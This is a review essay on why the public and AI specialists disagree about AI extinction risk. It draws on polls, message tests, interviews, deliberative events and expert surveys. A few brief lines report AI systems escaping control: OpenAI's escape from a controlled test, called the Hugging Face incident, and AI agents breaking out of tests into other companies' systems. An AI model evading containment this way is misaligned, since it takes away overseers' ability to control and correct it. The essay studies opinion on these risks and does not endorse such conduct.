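Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI seem unrealistic. They also engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these explanations in the case of AI.

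The fear-of-death explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against thoughts of death by dismissing the message and clinging to their existing worldview. Much of the paper's own evidence counts against this explanation. Its best example of public engagement is the surge of internet searches after news that teenagers had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots, which is a strong reminder of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about extinction.

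Polls since then further weaken the idea that people shut out the subject. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about a threat to human survival, and the share who named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction rose by ten points in 2026. Few people rank AI among their top issues. They may be avoiding a fear they admit to, but a simpler explanation is that they think other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26% who had rejected that statement in 2023. The reason they gave most often, at 36%, was that other problems, especially climate change, mattered more.

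If people underestimate exponential growth, they will think the danger from AI is further off than it is, and telling them that it is close should alarm them. The researchers Menon and Zhang tested this in March 2024, as UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports. They told randomly chosen groups of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People who heard 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than people who heard a later date. The test concerned jobs, and it did not establish whether respondents believed the forecasters, as ScienceBlog also notes. Still, if warnings of an imminent threat to their income did not worry people more, warnings of imminent superintelligence may not either.

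The self-reference effect has better support, from experiments on other topics. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives with an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a cut in training grants for doctors that left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the other, with 894, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's day. Comparison groups read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

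Personal stories made both dangers feel closer. The median reader of a personal story felt closer to the danger than roughly 65% of those who read the expert's story. The effect on policy opinions was less consistent. On satellites, the median personal-story reader was more supportive of protective measures than about 70% of expert-story readers, but on science funding the figure was only 56%. The researchers also changed their policy questions between the two experiments, which may explain part of that difference.

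On science funding, the personal stories changed the views of people who knew little about the subject and hardly affected the rest. If the same holds for AI, stories that make the danger personal would have worked best before ChatGPT, and may have less effect on Americans who have heard about AI for years. Such stories are also harder to write about extinction, because participants can easily picture a cancelled appointment, but a world without people offers no everyday experience to describe.

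### An evening at Harvard

Short texts may be a poor test of an argument that takes an hour to make. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put objections to him in a 35-minute conversation, and Soares took questions from the audience.

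*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from the same 89 people before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That 20-point rise in the median overstates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range, so a median that moves from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range rises by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same one.

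| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most. The self-described experts did not raise theirs, and the 20% who lowered them were only two people. The experts had probably heard the arguments before. They had started from estimates similar to those of the other groups, so they still had room to move up. The survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event, which is a weakness because people who had just changed their minds may have felt that they had known very little.

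The people who attended the talk were not typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023. Many respondents had just spent an hour in a room with Soares, who hoped to convince them, and some may have given the answer they thought he wanted even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and doubters may have been more likely to skip the second. Nobody surveyed a comparison group that heard a different talk. Soares and the moderator also co-wrote the paper, which discusses most of these limits.

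The audience heard Kestin's objections and still moved towards concern, whereas people in the AI Impacts survey who saw objections moved away from it. The samples are too different for a firm comparison, but replies may explain the difference. Soares could answer each objection as Kestin raised it, while the AI Impacts survey listed counterarguments without replies. An experiment could test this by randomly showing people an argument alone, with an objection, or with an objection and a reply.

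### What to call the problem

Campaigners also disagree about what to call their causes. Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies of labels for causes linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. In one, about 2,100 American adults saw a term, a description of it, or both. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well in all three versions. "Existential security" did poorly when shown without a description. "Longtermism", the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, did poorly in all three versions.

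In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated terms with their descriptions on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. The researchers estimated a 78% chance that a randomly chosen Briton would like AI safety more than longtermism. Many longtermists work on AI safety, and the same work is evidently much more popular when it is called AI safety than when it is called longtermism. The description of longtermism mentioned effects hundreds or thousands of years away, which may have put people off as much as the word did.

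The remaining study compared milder and more controversial descriptions of the same cause, each read by about 700 Americans. The mild description of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one mentioned the extinction of humanity. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the size of the difference depended on the cause. For pandemics the two versions were equally popular, though one warned of the destruction of humanity. This is further evidence that people don't reject a message just because it warns of the end of the world. They may only need to believe in the danger already, as they did with pandemics after Covid.

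Professional instinct isn't a reliable substitute for such tests. Rethink Priorities set up six questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions, about which of two labels the public would prefer or want to learn about. The bettors got four wrong, including one where they expected "effective giving" to beat "AI safety" in Britain. The pilots measured only whether people liked a label or were curious about it, not whether they believed the argument behind it.

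### Who gives the warning

Heads of AI companies are the most prominent people to warn of catastrophe, and the MaxDiff test did not vary who was speaking. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, varied the speaker more or less by accident. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which lines work.

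In late July 2026, the script argued that people should fear catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the August round, the full story of OpenAI's escape from a controlled test, which Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident, had come out. Engagious replaced the executives' fears with this story. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to both liberals and conservatives.

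The result fits what Kasperson and colleagues wrote about events that seem to reveal the future. It also makes sense for people who distrust company heads, since they can doubt the motives behind a prediction more easily than they can doubt an event. But the evidence is weak, because Engagious gives no numbers and changed other parts of the script too. It added an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't think applied to them, with the claim that it is dehumanising. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so a campaign for such rules may not need to settle the argument about extinction first.

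Another way to reach sceptics is moral reframing, which *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* defines as arguing for one's own position in terms of values that the other side holds. Conservatives put more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority and sanctity. An advocate might therefore warn conservatives that AI threatens families or degrades something sacred in human life, and raise inequality only with liberals. The technique has a mixed record on other subjects. American conservatives became more supportive of a progressive presidential candidate who talked about patriotism and family, but stressing conservative values did not reduce their opposition to a universal basic income.

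The evidence for AI is thin. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that social conservatives were less comfortable with AI driving cars or diagnosing disease, and set out to reduce that aversion. Democrats have since become the more worried party, so anyone trying to calm fears in 2026 would start with liberals. The theory's predictions about particular messages are also shaky. It predicts that an appeal to human dignity should suit conservatives, but in the Engagious groups the line about dehumanisation did slightly better with liberals.

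Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most American voters in an April 2026 survey chose stricter rules even if that might mean losing the lead in AI. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats and independents. Unlike most polls on AI safety, the survey made people choose between safety and the lead over China. Rivalry with China seems the obvious appeal to loyalty for those who want faster development, and some conservative men in the focus groups did worry that American rules would not bind China, though most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

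Some people may not respond to any argument about consequences. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a study in which most American opponents of AI said they would not change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial. The researchers interpret this as a sign of moral conviction. If they are right, evidence of safety would not reassure these opponents, and new evidence of danger would add little to their opposition. But people are poor judges of what would change their minds, and the study asked them to imagine proof that nobody has yet offered them.

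## Interviews, open answers and metaphors

In a message test, researchers write the arguments and participants choose among them, so the test can't detect a reason for fearing or dismissing AI that isn't on the list. Open-ended methods let people give their own reasons in an interview or a text box, and researchers look for patterns afterwards.

### What a count of mentions means

Researchers code free text to turn it into numbers. They read some of the answers, list the themes that recur, and tag every answer with the themes it contains. The answer "We have bigger problems, and computers can't do that yet" gets two tags. Having two people tag the same answers separately helps, since one may see a theme that the other doesn't.

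Far fewer people may mention a view than hold it, because most people type the first reason that occurs to them and stop. If 40% of people believe that AI will always stay under human control, and a quarter of them mention it, only 10% of people will have mentioned it. Surveys by Rethink Priorities suggest that the gap can be that large. In one, 48% of respondents leaned towards thinking that AI would do more good than harm. In another, people who disagreed with the CAIS statement on extinction explained why, and 8.8% of them mentioned AI's benefits. These people were probably at least as hopeful about AI as everyone else, so most of the hopeful ones probably gave other reasons.

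One way round the problem is to let people judge each other's answers. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had 1,000 Americans complete a sentence about what they wanted from efforts to make AI safe. They also ranked endings written by others, so they could support ideas they would never have thought of themselves. CIP concluded that people wanted regulation and rejected a "Wild West".

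### Why some people reject the CAIS statement

Rethink Priorities coded the answers of a little over 300 people, the 31.2% of a new sample who disagreed with the statement.

| Reason | Objectors who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
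| AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The first reason came from about 11% of everyone in the sample. It was commoner among younger objectors (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%).

The statement probably helped to put that reason first. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to the comparison. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". Someone who holds that view may still think AI is dangerous and support rules to make it safer. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons may provoke a backlash. An experiment could test this by removing the comparison for a random half of respondents.

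Many who said "not yet" seemed to think that a danger AI couldn't pose in 2023 was not worth worrying about then. One judged AI by Siri's failure to take dictation, and another recalled writing a paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity. Dismissing a future danger for now also requires believing that there will be enough warning or that preparation won't take long. Some objectors may have believed this without writing it down. The answers predate AI agents breaking out of tests into other companies' systems, so fewer people might give this reason today.

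These explanations may be rationalisations, since people often reach a judgement before they look for reasons. A person who finds extinction by AI silly may write that climate change is more urgent because that sounds more considered. If so, a campaigner who answers the stated reason won't change the person's mind. Researchers could test this by trying to correct the beliefs behind several of the objections, such as the idea that a system can only do what its programmers tell it. If people dropped the belief and still rejected the statement, the belief was probably not why they rejected it.

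### The failures people can see

Using AI may do little to correct such beliefs. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short stories about an invented chatbot called Waso, many based on real incidents. In one, a user asks for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and Waso suggests one containing a cereal with nuts. In another, Waso recommends a trip because the user hasn't taken one for months, although the user hasn't mentioned this recently. The researchers randomly assigned the stories to 960 people in the United States and asked what had gone wrong, what harm might follow and who should deal with it.

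Participants widely recognised faults in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed those that begin earlier, such as problems with how a company collects and uses data. They also named a wider range of risks than the researchers expected from earlier studies, perhaps because a story about a recipe is easier to think about than "the risks of AI".

The stories concern immediate harms, but the result may also be relevant to extinction risk. The main argument about losing control of AI starts with the unpredictability of training. People don't see this when they use a chatbot, so someone can use one skilfully every day and have no reason to suspect the problem.

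### What people compare AI to

Researchers can use metaphors to learn how people picture a technology they may struggle to describe directly. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like" and to say why. They recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, about 1,000 in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 usable answers.

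A language model converted each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. A clustering program then found 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. These covered about 90% of the answers.

| Share of answers | Metaphors |
|---|---|
| 7% to 10% each | tool, brain, search engine, assistant, robot, computer |
| 3% to 5% each | library, shaper of the future, genie, mirror, child, synthesiser, teacher |
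| 1% to 2% each | friend, lifeform, animal, unexplored realm, god, character from folklore |
| 0.5% | thief |

Few of these categories are mainly about danger, though the robots include the Terminator and some of the lifeforms grow beyond human control. But the researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, so someone who expects AI to kill everybody could still reasonably compare it to a calculator.

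Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor for humanlikeness, warmth and competence. For humanlikeness, a program hid the word "AI", and a language model estimated which pronoun would fit the gap:

score = log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") ÷ probability of "it"]

"He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as humanlike. For warmth, the researchers took lists of words that earlier studies had linked to warmth or coldness and averaged the numerical representations of the words in each list. They subtracted the cold average from the warm one to get a direction, then scored each metaphor from −1 to 1 by how closely its own representation matched that direction. They measured competence in the same way.

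The method makes odd mistakes. It scored "It grinds my gears", an idiom for being annoyed, as warm. It scored a comparison of AI to a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave as cold. Such errors may stay about the same each month, so they matter less for trends than for the researchers' conclusion that Americans generally see AI as warm and competent. That conclusion depends on a score of zero separating warm from cold, which isn't guaranteed.

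Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a 34% rise would take a share of 20% to about 27%. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. Americans still grew more pessimistic about AI between 2025 and 2026 in Quinnipiac's polls, so the warmer metaphors did not mean general approval.

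The scores were modestly related to trust. Age, sex, race, date and frequency of AI use together explained 12% of the differences in how much people trusted AI. Adding the 20 metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. Warmth and competence mattered more than humanlikeness. People who called AI a thief trusted it much less, while those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

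This doesn't show that a metaphor makes anyone trust AI. "It's a thief" already expresses an opinion, and someone who distrusts AI for other reasons may choose that metaphor. Participants also gave their metaphor just before answering the questions on trust, so they may have tried to keep their answers consistent. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, humanlike wording in articles hardly changed readers' views.

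Women trusted AI less than men did and chose metaphors that were colder but more humanlike. Nonwhite participants, especially Black participants, trusted AI more than white participants did and were more likely to compare it to a genie or a god. People over 37 trusted AI more than younger adults did, which fits the polls in which young adults are more worried.

The result for race is harder to reconcile with other research. Rafe and colleagues found that Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to be in the most alarmed group. Both findings could be true, because Rafe and colleagues analysed questions mostly about harms such as bias and misuse of data, while Cheng and colleagues asked about trust and willingness to use AI. People can rely on a tool and still worry about what its owners and others will do with it.

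### Three disputes about what AI is

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for the frames behind such descriptions in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, using a program that groups words with related meanings into topics. One topic, which they labelled existential risk, had "singularity" and "wipe out" among its nearest words. They used early versions of these topics to guide 57 interviews with 44 people who work with AI, including data scientists, managers and a salesman. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The interviewees' work set them apart from the general public, but most weren't specialists in AI risk.

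Anthis and colleagues found three recurring disputes. One is over whether experts build AI by writing rules or AI develops abilities by learning from huge amounts of data. This affects whether warnings sound credible, because someone who pictures programmers writing rules will find it hard to see how a system could acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

The dispute over mind is about whether AI is a tool or something closer to a colleague. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Sergio, dismissed the idea of an AI coworker as mostly a "marketing ploy". Another, Raymond, wanted a system that could refuse orders. He saw this independence, which frightens many people, as a safeguard, because an obedient system would let a malicious person do enormous damage.

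The moral dispute is about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees who discussed moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks. Deepak, a data scientist, compared AI companies to the colonial traders who bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it in Britain and sold the cloth back to India. His country's history gave him a reason to fear concentrated power that an American might not think of. Sergio, by contrast, said that when he hears words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

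Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning can backfire. As people repeat "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict rules", they may drop the call for rules and keep the prediction, which excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of slowing AI down, with helping to inspire the founding of OpenAI. They didn't measure how often this happens.

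One person coded all 49 hours of recordings, and the interviewer had raised many of the topics. The study is therefore a better guide to which frames exist than to how common they are.

### Which step people dispute

People who disagree about AI may differ over what will happen or over whether it would be bad. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to tell these apart using nearly eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third merged their results. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. Then they compared optimists with pessimists, including pairs who had never met, and looked for the basic disagreements that led to others.

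The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy would both find extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will gain new abilities and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually and defences will keep pace. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible because it would require software without a single error for a century or more.

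| Debate | Cause and effect | Forecasts | Present facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| AI and human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The rest of the disagreements were about definitions. Values mattered most in the debate over relationships. Neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the finding of Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, that AI companions can reduce loneliness, but he doubted that an artificial partner could offer what a human one does. That debate had only 65 optimistic or pessimistic conclusions, so its high figure for values could be partly chance.

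Koçak and colleagues say that theories based on worldviews and moral values would not predict this pattern. Cultural cognition arguably would, because if people fit their factual beliefs to their group's, a conflict of values will appear as a disagreement about consequences. An egalitarian and an individualist can both want a prosperous society and still make opposite forecasts about jobs, each in line with their own side's views. The analysis shows which premises people dispute when they argue aloud, but not why they hold the ones they do.

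In 76% of cases the models also had to supply at least one unstated premise, assuming the speaker was coherent. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. But a method that fills in missing premises can make a hunch look like an argument. Podcast guests also have hours to explain themselves, unlike someone typing a sentence into a survey.

### Whether discussion changes minds

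Deliberation gives ordinary people some of that time. In a deliberative poll, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The poll needs a control group that answers both surveys without taking part in the deliberation, because people change their answers anyway, as many of Annenberg's respondents did.

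Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes one such event, run before 2025, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Most participants in each country already thought that AI had a positive impact, and more did after deliberating. Meta ran the event to consult the public about chatbots, so the results don't show what people would conclude after discussing extinction.

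More recent deliberations have also focused on present products. In the October 2025 event in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed algorithms that help decide matters such as hiring and housing. The event also had control groups. The following month, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. The lab's announcement doesn't include the number of people who held that view before the discussion.

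In December 2024, vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan, held a workshop on regulating AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53.1% of participants changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30% changed theirs on whether to leave AI's effect on industry to the market. These percentages count changes in any direction, and many of the changes may be small.

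The Swiss assembly described in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) came closer to the question of control. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master", asked for limits on AI's power to decide for itself, and urged people not to treat it as human. But they grouped their proposals under five issues, and loss of control was not one of them.

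In a survey of 734 people before the assembly, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. But the survey and the proposals dealt with different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the forty members' views had changed. Only about a tenth of the people invited answered the survey, and a quarter of those volunteered for the assembly.

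*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each person did this in three ways: by joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other citizens, by sending an agent to speak for them, and by giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Participants changed their views significantly each time, and more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent represented them. Arguing may change people more than having someone argue for them, but joining the discussion also exposed them directly to what the agents wrote, and AI agents may persuade differently from people. Because the task presupposed that AI safety deserved a budget, the experiment couldn't show whether discussion makes people more or less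 convinced that the danger is real.

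## Disagreement among AI specialists

Specialists have had years to think about AI, compared with the few days citizens get in a deliberation, yet they still disagree about its risks. Lack of knowledge therefore can't be the only reason people disagree. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it close to zero.

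### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The largest survey of AI researchers is now three years old. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report on 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023 and made up 15% of those the team had contacted. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, and the average was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. (Nine people who answer 5% and one who answers 95% have a median of 5% and an average of 14%.)

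The team randomly gave other researchers slightly different versions of the question.

| What might cause extinction or severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The estimates in the last row are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates. The difference was larger than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 survey found the same pattern. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit lowered the average by less than two points,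 so either researchers expect any catastrophe to come this century or they paid little attention to the limit.

The wording of questions affected forecasts of timing even more. Overall, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that answers this sensitive to wording are not an accurate guide to the future. They also cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included examples of the odds of rare events.

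Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. Public polls show roughly the opposite, with people in China and Japan among the least worried. The researchers who studied in Asia also expected machines to outperform people 11 years sooner and gave extremely good outcomes a higher median probability (15% against 10%), so they may expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. Academics and researchers in industry gave extinction the same median probability, 5%.

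Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little about them gave 5%. Thinking about the subject may cause concern, or concern may lead people to think about it, as Grace and colleagues point out. (A much larger gap in the paper's appendix, where 71% and 34% gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, contradicts the medians printed in the same appendix.)

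The researchers' forecasts can also change quickly. In the 2022 survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. Little more than a year later, that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. This is a reason to be cautious about their extinction estimates too, though the median was 5% in both surveys.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent figures, from a panel of specialists surveyed in May and June 2026. The institute asked them about a different disaster, in which AI causes more than 10% of the world's people to die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental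 and physical work by 2030, the median estimate was 10%. Two experts who agree about the risk at each speed of progress could therefore give estimates five times apart, because one expects fast progress and the other slow.

Experts are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the same panel's earlier forecasts and found that about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

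### Tool or agent

To find the beliefs behind these differences, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections that AI researchers raised in earlier interviews.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

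Many people did not fit neatly into either cluster. Field found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A person can hold both views by thinking that a danger deserves attention, but less than it gets.

Many of the specialists did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety.

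| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem: making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: the idea that most goals give a system reason to protect itself and seek power | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory | 43% |

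The comparison in the last row shows that experts in a broad field often don't know terms from outside their own specialism. Some experts also held the idea without knowing the term, since 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

In Field's survey, AI specialists who knew terms from safety research were more worried about AI. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

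The figures support a modest version of this. People cannot have rejected an argument they have never encountered, so the doubts of many specialists are not judgments of the main arguments for AI risk. But the correlation would look the same if people who already feared AI sought out books about it and learned the terms there, or if joining a community gave people both the fear and the terms. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's study, and a fellowship provides colleagues, a reading list and a vocabulary together.

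These safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Field's averages for them are consistent with a group of only seven people, and their answers were extreme. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.3 for the claim that we can always turn AI off, compared with 2.9 among academics. Recalculating the correlations without them would be a simple way to check this.

Field also tested whether reading changes minds by giving each participant one of four texts at random. One was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but concern rose only slightly after reading, and the rise could have been due to chance. Field takes this as a sign that participants' worldviews were settled. Only 87 people remained at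 this stage, about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

### Two months of argument

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute held a much longer exchange between 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group were specialists in the subject, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over about two months they exchanged arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

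Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The institute traced the disagreement mainly to different long-run expectations and different general views of how the world works, such as how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. Someone who starts from humanity's long record of survival will want strong evidence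 before accepting a 20% chance of catastrophe this century, while someone who starts from the idea that people are building something cleverer than themselves will find the sceptics' 0.12% implausibly low.

These general views are not the cultural worldviews that Kahan measured, and the participants did not take his questionnaire. The institute also picked people because they disagreed, so the two groups' medians don't show how common each position is. Samples of specialists can give very different medians. The audience at the Harvard event, including ten self-described experts, had a median of 50% before the talk, although Kestin and Soares had adapted their question from the one that produced a median of 5% in 2023.

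### Safety and ethics

Two research communities study the dangers of AI: "AI safety", which focuses mostly on advanced systems that escape human control, and "AI ethics", which focuses mostly on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community grew out of overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, and that it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. If they are right, a hundred similar estimates from inside the community are weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones, because its members have learned from each other. The same caution applies to any close-knit field, including AI ethics.

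The ethics side mainly complains that speculation about the future distracts from present harms, as Richards and colleagues argued against the CAIS statement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the same complaint in covering the survey by Grace and colleagues, which was paid for by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Grace and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism of their survey. They described the subject only vaguely in their invitations so that worried researchers would not be more likely to accept, and they found no sign that non-response had distorted the results much.

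Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss a danger they haven't studied. Field compares scepticism about AI safety with the scepticism about climate science that delayed action on climate change. The comparison is weak because AI researchers don't agree about extinction risk to the extent that climate scientists agree about the cause of global warming.

Most AI researchers don't seem to see the two sets of concerns as rivals. In the 2023 survey, the scenarios that most often drew substantial or extreme concern were false information (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian control (73%) and worsening inequality (71%). The survey also asked whether society should give AI safety research higher priority, and 70% said it should. Half the respondents saw a definition of that research that included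 work on reducing bias and half saw one that didn't, but the two groups answered similarly.

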